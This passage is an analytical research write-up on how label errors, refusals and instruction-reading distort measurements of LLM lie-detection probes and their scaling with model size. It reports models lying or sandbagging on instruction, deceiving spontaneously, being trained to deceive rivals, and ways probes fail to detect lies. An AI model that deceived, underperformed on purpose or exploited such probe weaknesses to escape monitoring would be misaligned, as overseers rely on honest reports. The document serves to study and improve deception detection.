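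The drift towards E has the opposite effect. When the correct answer happens to be at E, the model gets it right by doing exactly what it does on the questions it gets wrong. A probe will probably score that answer like the model's other attempts to underperform, so the label error harms the probe less. Cacioli trained no probes, so we don't know which effect is stronger.

### Four causes of failure

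The simplest reason for a wrong label is that the model doesn't know the answer. It can't lie about an answer it doesn't know, and it will give wrong answers even when asked for the truth. If c0 is 1 minus the ordinary accuracy, g can't exceed that accuracy, because c1 is at most 1. Llama-3-8B answers 38% of the MMLU-Pro questions correctly, so even if it followed every instruction, its g would be at most 0.38, and a perfect detector of wrong answers would score 0.69. For a model that answers 80% correctly, the limits are 0.80 and 0.90. Probe scores would therefore rise with size even if every model followed every instruction, unless the researcher kept only questions each model could answer, as Vaugrante and colleagues did.

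Weak instruction following accounts for much of the remaining label noise in small models. Qwen knew many of the answers and could avoid them, but telling it to "underperform" didn't make it do so. Reasoning before answering can help a lot. In *Inverse IFEval*, Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025) gave models lists of easy questions and told them to get only a certain number right, such as five out of ten. The 186 tasks were split evenly between English and Chinese. The version of Qwen3-30B that answers directly scored 14% in English and 6% in Chinese, while the version that reasons first scored 57% and 93%. These tasks also require the model to keep count, so a low score doesn't always mean the model failed to give wrong answers.

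Degenerate output is a third cause. The model produces a response in the right format that has little or nothing to do with the question, as when the Llama models chose option I. Such a response can match its label only by accident.

The fourth cause is refusal. A model may interpret the instruction correctly but decline to follow it. The other three causes should become rarer as models improve, but refusal could become more common.

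### Refusal in more capable models

When the instruction to deceive was in the user's message, o1 systematically refused, or the system returned an error about a possible violation of OpenAI's usage policy. Claude 3.5 Sonnet either refused or revealed the deception. In one case, it wrote that it would claim 314 + 527 = 731, then noted that this was incorrect and gave the correct sum. An answer key would mark 731 as false, but the full response would not deceive anyone who read it.

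GPT-4o is the clearest example of how this could reverse a trend. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports that it scored slightly higher than Llama 3.3 70B (84.0% against 80.5%) on a 200-question sample of MMLU, a four-option test of general knowledge. But when the user message included an instruction to deceive, GPT-4o complied 42% of the time and Llama 99%. A probe with a true AUROC of 0.95 on both models would have a measured AUROC of about 0.95 on Llama but only 0.69 on GPT-4o, so lying would seem harder to detect in the more capable model. Some of GPT-4o's failures to comply may have been plain correct answers rather than refusals.

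Models also often don't lie when a prompt pressures them to lie without instructing them to. Ren and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied in 26.6% of their scenarios, and that no model they reported was openly honest in more than 46%. At least 27% of Claude's responses were therefore evasions, refusals or cases in which it held no clear belief, and neither "lie" nor "honest" is a suitable label for most of these. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* used the same scenarios but counted only cases with a clear belief and a clear statement. Claude 4 Sonnet was honest in 93.5% of those cases, so labelling them all as lies would be wrong more than nine times in ten.

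Published comparisons may understate the problem because researchers tend to leave out models that won't lie. Vaugrante and colleagues omitted Claude 3.5 Sonnet from their results. Cooney and colleagues dropped one of their fine-tuned versions of Qwen 3.5 27B because it didn't lie consistently enough to supply training data for their detectors.

This is good evidence that some capable models resist instructions to lie, most likely because of their safety training. It is weaker evidence that resistance grows with size, because the developers of GPT-4o, o1 and Claude don't publish parameter counts, and none of these experiments compares refusals across several sizes of one model family.

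### Errors in other kinds of label

Some datasets label answers as lies based on a change in the model's answer rather than an instruction to lie. Harm Pressure, part of a lie-detection benchmark by Kretschmar and colleagues, uses multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge, such as how to make biological weapons. A model's wrong answer to a question framed as harmful counts as a lie if the model answers the same question correctly under several harmless phrasings.

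Cooney and colleagues audited this dataset by asking a "helpful-only" model, which doesn't refuse harmful requests, whether it agreed with the answer marked as correct in each sample. It disagreed in 34% of the samples labelled "lying" and 13% of those labelled "honest". All the samples came from Llama 3.3 70B. Much of the disagreement seems to come from errors in the original question bank, where the auditing model flagged 20% of questions as having the wrong answer marked, 8% as having several possible answers and 2% as having none. Manual spot checks found a similar error rate.

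If every disputed label were wrong, g would be 1 − 0.34 − 0.13 = 0.53, and a detector with a true AUROC of 0.90 would appear to score 0.71. That is probably too pessimistic, because the checker also makes mistakes, and a model that sincerely believed a wrongly marked answer would still be lying if it switched to another one. The disputes fall mainly on the "lying" samples, plausibly because a model that is unsure about a badly written question is more likely to change its answer when the wording changes, and the dataset counts that change as a lie.

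Cooney and colleagues also checked a separate version of the dataset, which Wang and colleagues had built with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The checker marked only one label as wrong, and the researchers judged that label correct. The checker also flagged 15 questions as potentially ambiguous. The labels could be better because the model was more capable or because the dataset was built more carefully. Each version used only one model, so there is no way to tell which.

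Labels based on what a model reports about itself have a different weakness, because some models confess to hidden behaviours they don't have. Cooney and colleagues asked unmodified models 11 yes-or-no questions about sandbagging, such as whether they had been trained to imitate a weaker model in evaluations. Llama 3.1 8B falsely confessed on six questions and Llama 3.3 70B on three. Gemma 3 27B, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b never did. On 160 questions about four other hidden behaviours, Llama 3.3 70B falsely confessed 31 times, Qwen 3.6 27B four times and Qwen 3.5 27B once.

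Wording affects these answers too. Llama 3.3 70B said it had a "hidden objective" but denied having a "secret objective". A version fine-tuned to have such an objective gave the same two answers, so one of them had to be wrong.

The false-confession rate fell between the two Llama models, but size can't be the main reason for the overall pattern, since models with 20 and 27 billion parameters did better than the one with 70 billion. Recency and training probably matter more. Cooney and colleagues note that one widely used index ranks Llama 3.3 70B below a reasoning model from 2026 with only 2 billion parameters. Capability and parameter count are therefore poor substitutes for each other when a comparison spans several model generations.

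Language-model judges add errors of their own. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) applied two judge prompts to the same 200 responses from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. One prompt marked 23.5% as deceptive and the other 30.0%, and their labels differed on 27 responses. After further training had made the model more deceptive, the two rates were 57.5% and 74.0%. The gap grew from 6.5 to 16.5 percentage points, so a judge's error rate estimated on one model may not hold for another.

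### Does the error fall with size?

The most direct evidence comes from *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, which reports two tests on several sizes of the same models. In the first, the prompt asked the model to reach a particular accuracy on the 200 MMLU questions. For targets below the model's ordinary accuracy, the table gives the average distance from the target in percentage points, so a lower number means better compliance. The second test put the model under pressure, and the last column gives the share of its clear statements that were lies.

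| Model | Ordinary accuracy | Average miss | Lies under pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.0% | 21.8 | 44% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 79.5% | 40.2 | 44% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 81.5% | 39.5 | 29% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 68.5% | 30.0 | 40% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 80.5% | 42.4 | 48% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 82.5% | 23.3 | 52% |

Accuracy rises with size in both families, but compliance doesn't consistently. The smallest model came closest to its targets in the Llama family, and the largest did in the Qwen family. Part of the difference is an artefact, because a model that ignores the instruction misses its target by more if its ordinary accuracy is higher. But this can explain only about 12 of the 18 points between Llama 8B and 70B. The report concludes that models that follow instructions better are easier to make underperform, but the results from these two families don't support that.

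Under pressure, larger Qwen models lied more often than smaller ones, whereas the largest Llama model lied less often than the smaller Llama models. If a researcher labelled every answer given under pressure as a lie, the labels would become more accurate with size for Qwen and less accurate for Llama.

Other comparisons are just as mixed. On the tasks by Zhang and colleagues, Qwen3-235B outscored Qwen3-30B by 8 points in English and 14 in Chinese among versions that answer directly. Among versions that reason first, the gap was only about 1 point. Vaugrante and colleagues also fine-tuned models to deceive on one topic and stay accurate on others. GPT-4o mini deceived on the chosen topic 92% of the time and the larger GPT-4o 65%, but the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro deceived more often (58%) than Gemini 1.5 Flash (45%).

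The rate of spontaneous deception has a slightly clearer trend. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) measured how often open-weight models deceived on ordinary prompts that gave them no reason to lie. Larger models tended to deceive less, but size accounted for only about a third of the variation, and newer versions of a model were sometimes more deceptive than older ones.

Comparisons across model sizes therefore support only part of the premise. Larger models know more, so fewer of their labels are wrong for lack of knowledge, and they may deceive somewhat less when nobody asks them to. There is much weaker evidence that they more reliably obey instructions to lie or underperform. Most of that evidence comes from separate experiments on small and large models. When researchers tested several sizes of one model family in the same way, compliance sometimes rose with size and sometimes fell.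 The Harm Pressure audit covers only one model, so it can't show a trend. Correcting a scaling result for label noise will require measuring compliance on every model in it, with the same prompts that produced the labels.

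## When a probe reads the instruction instead of the behaviour

Disobedience lowers a probe's measured score only if the probe detects lying. But a probe can instead learn to detect the instruction, because a language model carries information about its prompt into the activations of later tokens. Such a probe separates the two instruction groups perfectly however often the model disobeys, so it scores as well on a weak model as on a strong one.

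In the trivia example, such a probe would flag all 100 answers the small model gave when told to lie, including the 40 that were true. Under the instruction labels, those 40 count as correct detections, so the probe scores 1.0.

### High scores without any lies

In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Dylan Jayabahu ran a control in which the model couldn't lie. The prompt contained a secret value and an instruction to be either honest or deceptive about it, but Jayabahu inserted a prewritten reply that mentioned no value. Probes applied to the activations over the reply still distinguished the two instructions with an AUROC of 0.989 to 1.000.

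Those tests reused rounds of the game that also supplied training data. On new rounds with new instruction wordings, the AUROC was 0.66 to 0.95. The probes in this stricter test also had less training data, so the drop doesn't show how much the overlap helped. A high score on instruction labels isn't enough to show that a probe detects lies.

The standard design for deception probes raises the same problem, because researchers insert the same true statement under both instructions. Natarajan and colleagues argue that the resulting probes detect the *intent* to deceive. But Jayabahu points out that if "intent" means that the prompt asked for a lie, the intent and instruction labels are identical by definition. A probe's score on such data therefore cannot be used to distinguish intent from instruction.

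A probe might only be recognising words like "falsehood" in the instruction. To check, Jayabahu trained probes on four wordings of the instruction and tested them on a fifth, this time while Gemma-2-9B gave its own answers. At layers 24 and 32 of 42, the AUROC was at least 0.974 whichever wording was left out. At layer 8, it was only 0.404 for one wording, apparently the one without such words. The deeper layers therefore seem to represent what the instruction asks for, not just its vocabulary.

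How much this matters depends on how often the model obeys the instruction, which varied greatly with the wording. Gemma-2-9B lied on every relevant trial under one instruction to deceive, on 89% under a softer version and on 3.8% under a hint. Since it never lied under the honest instruction, the instruction and behaviour labels agreed on 100%, 94.5% and 51.9% of trials. A probe that detects the instruction would score perfectly against the instruction labels in all three cases.

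### The ally and rival game

Jayabahu's main experiment shows how little the training data may reveal about what a probe has learned. The system prompt states a secret bit, for example that an access flag is set to 1. The user claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the value. The model is supposed to tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. It answers in a code that changes on every trial, such as L for 0 and K for 1. Jayabahu records four labels, shown here for that example:

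| Label | What it records | Ally asks | Rival asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| truth | the secret bit | 1 | 1 |
| action | the answer the game calls for | 1 | 0 |
| token | whether the letter for that answer comes first or second alphabetically | first (K) | second (L) |
| emitted | the answer the model gives, decoded | depends on the model | depends on the model |

On ally trials, the "truth" and "action" labels are always equal, so a probe trained on those trials to predict the true bit is the same as one trained to predict the prescribed answer. On rival trials the labels are opposites, so the probe's AUROCs against them must add up to 1.

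Jayabahu used reinforcement learning to train Gemma-2-9B until it answered every rival falsely. At the final layer, probes trained only on ally trials had an average AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit on rival trials across three training runs. This means that the probes ranked the prescribed answer almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.994, so the low score is not evidence that the model had learned to hide the truth. Probes trained on both ally and rival trials recovered the true bit with an AUROC of 1.000 in all three runs.

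The reversal also appeared without reinforcement learning, when a prompt told Gemma-2-9B or Qwen2.5-14B to deceive rivals (AUROCs of 0.015 and 0.019). Training the probe on ally trials doesn't always produce the reversal. Two other models had learned to give every rival the same answer whatever the bit was, and their ally-trained probes scored 0.815 and 0.969. In the main experiment, the model's answers to rivals always matched the prescribed ones, so the result can't show whether the probe was following the model's actual answers or the prescribed ones.

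Jayabahu qualifies this result. The probes trained on both kinds of trial had about twice as many examples, roughly 700 against 350. They also needed labelled lies, which a developer won't have for a model that nobody has caught lying. And because the prompt states the secret bit, the probe may be reading a retained copy of the prompt rather than a belief. In a harder version, the model had to work out the bit by comparing two quantities. A probe trained on both kinds of trial still reached 1.000 on Gemma-2-9B in the deeper layers, but no model lied to rivals reliably in that version. The experiment establishes that a score below chance isn't proof that a model no longer represents the truth. It doesn't show that this explains the low scores in other studies.

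Another result bears directly on comparisons between models. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B 14 different instructions on how to treat rivals and trained a new ally-only probe for each. The new probes' AUROCs on rival trials ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. A probe trained under a fifteenth instruction and then left unchanged scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on all 14. In the most extreme case, both probes were perfect on held-out ally trials, but on the same rival trials the new probe scored 0.080 and the unchanged one scored 0.986.

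Researchers who compare models of different sizes normally have to train a new probe for each model, because each has its own activations. Some of those probes may track the truth and others the prescribed answer, even if the models represent both equally well.

### The choice of instructions

The instructions used to train a probe also affect what it learns. The choice of instruction pair explained 70.6% of the variation in probe performance on Gemma-2-9B, and 71.0% when Natarajan and colleagues repeated the analysis on Llama-3.3-70B. On the Llama model, the choice of fact set explained only 4.5%. These shares partly reflect how widely the team varied each factor, but they still suggest that different reasonable instruction pairs can produce different lie detectors.

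On Gemma-2-9B, the probe trained with the default "honest person" and "deceptive person" prompts had an AUROC of 0.984 on a game whose prompt explicitly asks for lies. Its AUROC was 0.374 on one part of the MASK benchmark, where the prompt pressures the model to lie about facts it knows. An instruction pair about dishonesty under pressure raised the second score to 0.697, but the team picked that pair after seeing the results, so the gain is an upper limit.

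In one MASK prompt, the model plays a Boeing spokesperson who must protect the company's reputation and is asked whether Boeing knew about software problems before the 737 MAX crashes. The default probe flagged a truthful answer as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may treat the truth as deceptive when the role calls for a lie. A simpler possibility is that the probe reacted to the prompt and would have flagged any answer, but one example isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

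### What this does to a trend with model size

The three models in the earlier example lie 60%, 80% and 98% of the time when told to, and 2% of the time otherwise. A probe that detects the instruction perfectly and responds to nothing else would score 1.0 against instruction labels on all three.

A researcher then relabels every answer by what the model did. With 1,000 answers in each group, the smallest model lies 600 times when told to lie and 20 times when not, or 620 times in total. The other 1,380 answers are honest, and 400 of them come from the group told to lie. The probe flags every answer in that group and none in the other, so it catches 600 of the 620 lies (97%) and correctly leaves 980 of the 1,380 honest answers unflagged (71%). When a probe gives only two possible scores, its AUROC is the average of these two percentages, which is 0.84 here. The same calculation gives 0.90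 for the middle model and 0.98 for the largest.

In general, if the two groups are equally large and s stands for c1 + c0:

AUROC of an instruction detector on behaviour labels = 0.5 + g / (2s(2 − s))

The table compares this probe with one that detects lying and has a true AUROC of 0.95 on every model. The last two rows use only the answers given under an instruction to lie.

| Probe detects | Scored against | 2 billion | 8 billion | 80 billion |
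|---|---|---|---|---|
| the instruction | instruction labels | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| the instruction | behaviour labels | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| lying | instruction labels | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| lying | behaviour labels | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| the instruction | behaviour labels, told to lie | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| lying | behaviour labels, told to lie | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Relabelling removes a false trend for the probe that detects lying, but it creates one for the probe that detects the instruction. This second trend would be very persuasive, because the researcher has checked every label and the error, 1 − AUROC, still falls from 0.16 to 0.02 as the models grow. But the probe hasn't changed, and it doesn't detect lying in any of the models. The error falls only because the instruction predicts the behaviour more often in larger models.

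Reporting both scores helps distinguish the two detectors, because the instruction detector does better on instruction labels and the lie detector does better on behaviour labels. These gaps are 0.16 and 0.19 in the smallest model but only 0.02 in the largest, because there the two sets of labels are almost identical. Most real probes probably respond to a mixture of the instruction and the behaviour, which would make the gaps harder to interpret.

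### Holding the instruction fixed

A more direct test is whether the probe ranks lies above honest answers when all the answers were given under the same instruction. A probe that detects only the instruction cannot separate these answers, so it scores 0.5, as in the table.

Jayabahu tried this on Gemma-2-9B, training probes to recognise the deceptive instruction and then testing them on new rounds and new wordings. Every test prompt contained an instruction to deceive a rival. The model complied 238 times and disobeyed 52 times. The probes' AUROC for distinguishing compliance from disobedience was 0.705 at layer 8 and 0.689 at layer 24, but 0.365 at the final layer.

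Results for individual wordings were even less consistent. Only two of the five wordings met Jayabahu's minimum of 25 compliant and 25 disobedient cases. Their final-layer AUROCs were 0.607 and 0.080, and the second means that the probe ranked disobedient cases above compliant ones almost every time. The two AUROCs were on opposite sides of 0.5 at four of the five layers tested. These opposite results came from different probes, because each wording was tested with its own probe, trained on the other four wordings. Jayabahu draws no conclusion about whether such probes track lying.

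The test was impossible with Qwen2.5-14B because the model followed the deceptive instruction on all 1,490 trials. A model that follows the instruction more often gives fewer honest answers to compare with its lies. To get 25 honest answers on average, a researcher would need about 63 instructed answers from the 2-billion-parameter model in the example, 125 from the middle one and 1,250 from the largest. With 1,000 instructed answers from each, a probe that ranked them at random would usually score between 0.46 and 0.54 on the smallest model and between 0.37 and 0.63 on the largest. If a study gives every model the same number of questions, its evidence will therefore be weakest for the most capable models.

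When a model rarely disobeys its prompt, researchers can insert the disobedient answers themselves. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) asked three models almost 1,500 factual questions. Each model answered truthfully as an ordinary assistant and falsely when the prompt gave it a persona such as a flat-earther. A probe could do well on these answers just by detecting the persona, so the team also inserted both true and false answers after the persona prompt. The prompt then no longer predicted whether an answer was true.

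The table gives AUROCs for four probes on Llama 3.3 70B. In the last column, the correct answer breaks a formatting rule and the wrong one follows it. For example, the prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the choices are "(13)" and "[11]".

| Probe's training data | Each answer under its own prompt | Both under the persona prompt | Correct answer breaks the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| honest or dishonest instruction (Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues) | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
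| answers to "Did you lie?" (Cooney and colleagues) | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| true and false answers to the same prompt (the DolusChat dataset) | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| true and false statements, plus questions with an order to answer wrongly (von Klinski and colleagues) | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The first two probes lost all their apparent ability once the prompt no longer revealed the label. Both were trained on examples in which the instruction and the label agreed. Performance barely changed for the DolusChat probe, whose training data paired true and false answers to the same prompt.

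A probe that detected only the instruction would score 0.5 in the second column, but the "Did you lie?" probe scored well below that, at 0.328. It must also respond to something that makes true answers look like lies. One candidate is disobedience, since a model playing a flat-earther breaks character when it says the Earth is round. The last column supports this, because all but one of the earlier probes the team tested scored below chance there, including the DolusChat probe, which was very stable in the previous test. The fourth probe's perfect score is less impressive than it looks, because von Klinski and colleagues designed its training data to remove this confound.

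If the prompt always asks for a lie, the lies are exactly the answers that obey it, so a probe that detects obedience could score 1.0 on this test without detecting lies. The test also doesn't control for other differences between lies and honest answers, such as question difficulty. Cacioli's small models disobeyed more often on questions they found easy, so a probe that responds to difficulty might also pass.

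Studies of spontaneous deception avoid the obedience problem because they never tell the model whether to deceive. Luikham gave Llama-3.1-70B scenarios with an incentive to deceive, such as a factory safety log that would bring heavy fines if it mentioned an injury. A probe trained on instructed deception reached a balanced accuracy of 0.893 on these scenarios, compared with 0.934 for one trained on spontaneous deception. A probe that detected only the instruction would have scored about 0.5, so this is good evidence that a probe trained on instruction labels can learn something about deception itself.

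The 0.893 comes from the best combination of layer and token position that Luikham tried. At layers 20 and 25, the same kind of probe scored 0.500. Luikham also trained classifiers to distinguish fabrication, omission and honesty, and those trained on instructed examples recognised only 16% of spontaneous fabrications. A probe trained on spontaneous deception and tested on instructed deception did better than the reverse, with a balanced accuracy of 0.980.

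The directions that separated deceptive from honest activations overlapped only partly between the two settings. While the model was answering, their cosine similarity (1 for identical directions, about 0 for unrelated ones) was 0.52 for fabrication and 0.44 for omission. At the last prompt token, the similarities were only 0.05 and 0.01. Spontaneous deception was barely detectable at that point, and even a probe trained on it reached a balanced accuracy of only 0.530. The results cover a single model, so they can't show whether the overlap changes with size.

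*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* reports results for a lie detector on Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B. The detector's overall AUROC rose from 0.94 on the smaller model to 0.98 on the larger one, but most of the deceptive answers came from prompts with an added instruction to deceive. When the team compared each deceptive answer with a truthful answer to the same scenario, AUROC was 0.90 to 1.00 for instructed deception. For spontaneous deception, it was 0.54 to 0.61 on the smaller model and 0.53 to 0.72 on the larger one, depending on the detector's training data. At its usual cut-off, the detector flagged 9% of the smaller model's spontaneous lies and 2% of the larger model's.

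Instruction reading probably doesn't fully explain the gap, which also appeared for a detector trained on the original DolusChat data, where the true and false answers share a prompt. Many of the missed lies are also subtle. In one case, the "deceptive" answer discloses a security breach in nearly the same words as the truthful one, so it is doubtful whether a detector should flag it.

Even so, the overall scores don't reliably show the effect of model size, because the mix of lies changed too. Spontaneous lies made up 9.1% of the smaller model's deceptive answers and 4.2% of the larger model's. Suppose the detector had an AUROC of 0.975 on instructed lies and 0.60 on spontaneous ones in both models. The overall AUROC would still rise from 0.94 to 0.96, only because a smaller share of the larger model's lies were spontaneous.

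## Scaling results for probes and monitors that depend on behaviour

Several teams report that lie detectors work better on larger or more capable models. Label noise can explain such a trend only if the weaker models disobeyed much more often than the stronger ones, and the formulas for measured scores give the size of the difference required. In four of the studies, either the labels or the final result depended on the models' behaviour.

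| Study | Models | Source of the labels | Check on behaviour | Reported trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Caught in the Act* | 6, from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters | the answer the model had to argue for | another model screens the arguments | probe accuracy rises from chance, or from below 0.7, to 0.8 |
| Cooney and colleagues | 31, from 2 billion to 1 trillion | an honest or a lying system prompt | the model knows the answer, but may not have lied | rank correlations with capability of 0.41 to 0.71 |
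| Hollinsworth and colleagues | 9, in three families | a judge's reading of each action | episodes with no sign of the hidden task are left out | all probes do far worse on the smallest models |
| *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* | Llama from 1 to 405 billion, Qwen from 0.6 to 32 billion | prewritten truthful and deceptive replies | not needed to train the detector | undetected deception falls from 34% to 14% |

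### Arguments for an assigned answer

*Caught in the Act* covers four ordinary Qwen 2.5 models and two DeepSeek models that reason before answering. The researchers took questions from MMLU, kept one right and one wrong option for each, and told each model to write a short, persuasive argument for one of them. They labelled arguments for the wrong option as deceptive and trained a logistic regression to predict the label from the model's activations at the final token.

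According to the abstract, the probes' accuracy was at chance for models with 1.5 billion parameters, but a figure caption gives only a score under 0.7 for models below 3 billion. The Qwen models with 7 and 14 billion parameters reached about 0.8, and the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model reached 0.9.

The shares of deceptive responses mentioned earlier, 66.5% for the smallest Qwen model and 79.2% for the largest, have no stated denominator. It is most likely 400 arguments for wrong options. A figure shows 400 samples per model, and 266 and 317 out of 400 are 66.5% and 79.25%, while no whole number out of 200 gives 79.2%. The 400 probably don't include arguments for right options, because then even a fully obedient model would have scored only about 50%.

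The disobedient responses may never have reached the probe, since the researchers list filtering as a step before collecting activations and training the probe. In the filtering step, another model checks whether each argument supports the assigned option, avoids mentioning the other one, and sounds persuasive and formal. If the researchers dropped every argument that failed, the small model's probe just had somewhat fewer deceptive examples to learn from.

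Suppose instead that they kept everything, and that c0 was zero. A perfect detector would then score 0.83 on the smallest model and 0.90 on the largest. A measured accuracy of 0.80 on the largest would mean a true accuracy of 0.88, and an equally good probe would score 0.75 on the smallest. Errors in the test labels would therefore lower the smallest model's score by only 0.05 relative to the largest model's. That is at most half of the trend if the smallest model's measured score was just under 0.7, and a sixth of it if that score was at chance. Errors in the training labels would add a little more, because the smallest model would need about 1.4 times as many examples as the largest to train an equally good probe.

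Ignorance is a better explanation than disobedience. The prompt has the same wording whether the assigned option is right or wrong, which is a strength of the design because the probe can't succeed by detecting an instruction to lie. But the identical wording also means that a model's activations can reveal a lie only if the model can tell which option is right, and the researchers don't describe checking whether it could.

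Suppose a model favours the correct option on a share k of the questions and always argues for the option it is assigned. It is then lying in a share k of the cases where it argues for the wrong option, and in 1 − k of the cases where it argues for the right one, because there it favours the other option. Measured against the model's beliefs, g is therefore 2k − 1, and a perfect lie detector scores (1 + g)/2 = k, which is the model's own accuracy on the questions. Filtering out disobedient answers doesn't raise this score.

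A rough estimate suggests that this limit matters. In the safety tests described earlier, Qwen 2.5 7B answered 68.5% of a sample of four-option MMLU questions correctly, which is the score it would get if it knew 58% of the answers and guessed the rest. With two options, it would then get 79% right, close to the accuracy the probe reached on that model. The two sets of questions differed, so the match may be a coincidence. Still, much of the trend could reflect differences in what the models know.

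Probes can work on small models. *Rift* (2026) reports results for Qwen2.5-1.5B on capital cities, which even a small model mostly knows. A probe trained only on English answers separated honest from lying answers in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German with an AUROC of 1.000. This fits the explanation that probes fail on small models when the models don't know the answers, but doesn't prove it, because a probe that detected an instruction to lie could score just as well.

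*Caught in the Act* also reports that larger models have more directions that encode deception. The researchers repeatedly removed the direction a probe had found and trained a new probe, until accuracy fell to chance. They found about 20 directions in the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and nearly 100 in the 14-billion-parameter one. But the count depends on how far accuracy starts above chance, so anything that lowers the small models' scores also lowers their count. Larger models also have more activations per token, which leaves more directions to find.

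### Thirty-one models told to lie

Cooney and colleagues built their test from trivia questions, with about 5,000 answers per model. Each question appears twice, once after a system prompt telling the model to be honest and once after one telling it to lie, drawn from 64 prompts of each kind. Each model had to know the answers, so ignorance should cause few label errors. But they describe no check that the answers given under the lying prompts were false, so many labels could still be wrong because the model answered truthfully despite the prompt.

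They compared four detectors:

- a judge, GPT-5.5 Pro, which reads the model's reasoning and answer but not the system prompt, and calls the answer a lie if it rates its confidence at 8 or more out of 10;
- the Apollo probe, their version of the probe by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues;
- a probe that reads the activations as the model answers the question "did you lie?";
- a classifier that uses the model's yes-or-no answers to 50 unrelated questions.

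All four had higher balanced accuracy on models that score better on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a combined measure of capability.

The researchers don't estimate how many labels were wrong, but their scores for individual models let us bound the error. Let g be the difference in how often a model lies when instructed to lie and when instructed to be honest. A detector that responds only to lying can score at most (1 + g)/2 on instruction labels. The judge scored 0.85 on Qwen3-4B, so if it is such a detector, g was at least 0.70. The Apollo probe scored 0.64 on the same model, which is 0.14 above chance. Dividing 0.14 by 0.70 gives 0.20, so the probe's true balanced accuracy was at most 0.70, compared with its best measured scores of 0.95 on other models.

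The same calculation for other models gives:

| Model | Judge | Lowest possible g | Apollo probe, measured | Apollo probe, highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
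| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| MiniMax-M2 | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.85 |

The Gemma 4 family has the clearest trend with size. The Apollo probe's score rises by 0.16 from the smallest model to the largest. The smallest model's true score is at most 0.83 and the largest model's is at least 0.95, so label noise can explain no more than a quarter of the rise. The Qwen3 family has no steady trend, since the probe did no better on the 32-billion-parameter model than on the 8-billion-parameter one. Among the Qwen models, generation mattered more than size. The probe scored 0.64 on Qwen3-4B and 0.89 on Qwen3.5-4B, which is the same size.

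The bound also applies to groups of models. Among the models that write out their reasoning, seven score below 20 on the capability index and eleven score 42 or more. The Apollo probe averaged 0.78 on the weaker group and 0.88 on the stronger one. With the largest correction the judge's scores allow, the weaker group's average rises to 0.84. Even if the stronger group's labels were perfect, a gap of nearly 0.05 would remain, so label noise could explain at most about 55% of the original gap. If both groups get the largest correction, label noise explains about a quarter of the original gap.

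Comparing detectors on one model can also show whether low scores come from wrong labels, because wrong labels lower every detector's score. On MiniMax-M2, the judge, the Apollo probe and the "did you lie?" probe all scored between 0.72 and 0.74, although the model is well above the weaker group in capability. This pattern would appear if the model often ignored the lying prompts. On Gemma 4 31B, three detectors scored 0.94 or more, but the "did you lie?" probe scored only 0.68. If the other three respond to lying, the labels must be good, and the low score is due to a problem with the probe.

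Better labels would make little difference on the most capable models. Kimi K2.6 ranks highest on the index, and because the judge scores 0.98 on it, correcting the labels could change the Apollo probe's score of 0.84 by only 0.01.

### When the bound fails

The analysis so far assumes that the judge responds to the lie and not to the instruction to lie. The judge can't see the system prompt, but a reasoning model often restates its instructions before answering. It might write that it has been asked to mislead the user and still give the right answer. The judge has to decide whether the answer contradicts what the model seems to believe, so a careful judge would not flag this answer. But its prompt also states that a true statement can be a lie, and a judge that has just read a plan to deceive may flag the answer anyway.

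In that case the judge can score 0.85 no matter how rarely the model lies. If g on Qwen3-4B were 0.40, the Apollo probe's measured score of 0.64 would correspond to a true score of 0.85, about the same as its score on many of the most capable models. Checking a few hundred of the small models' answers against the trivia answer key would show whether g is that low.

A judge that misses some lies is a smaller problem, because the true g is then higher than the bound implies and the right correction is smaller.

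The probe may also respond to the instruction to lie, as a probe with the same kind of training data seemed to do in the persona test by von Klinski and colleagues. In that case, correcting its score for disobedience would be a mistake. The trend would be real, but it would show that instructions to lie are easier to read in more capable models, not that lies are.

### What else moves the scores

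The judge's trend has a different cause. Its four lowest scores, from 0.52 to 0.60, are for Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 2 9B and two Gemma 3 models, none of which writes out its reasoning. A wrong trivia answer alone doesn't show whether a model lied or made a mistake, so the judge has little evidence for these models. The four models are also among the oldest and weakest in the study.

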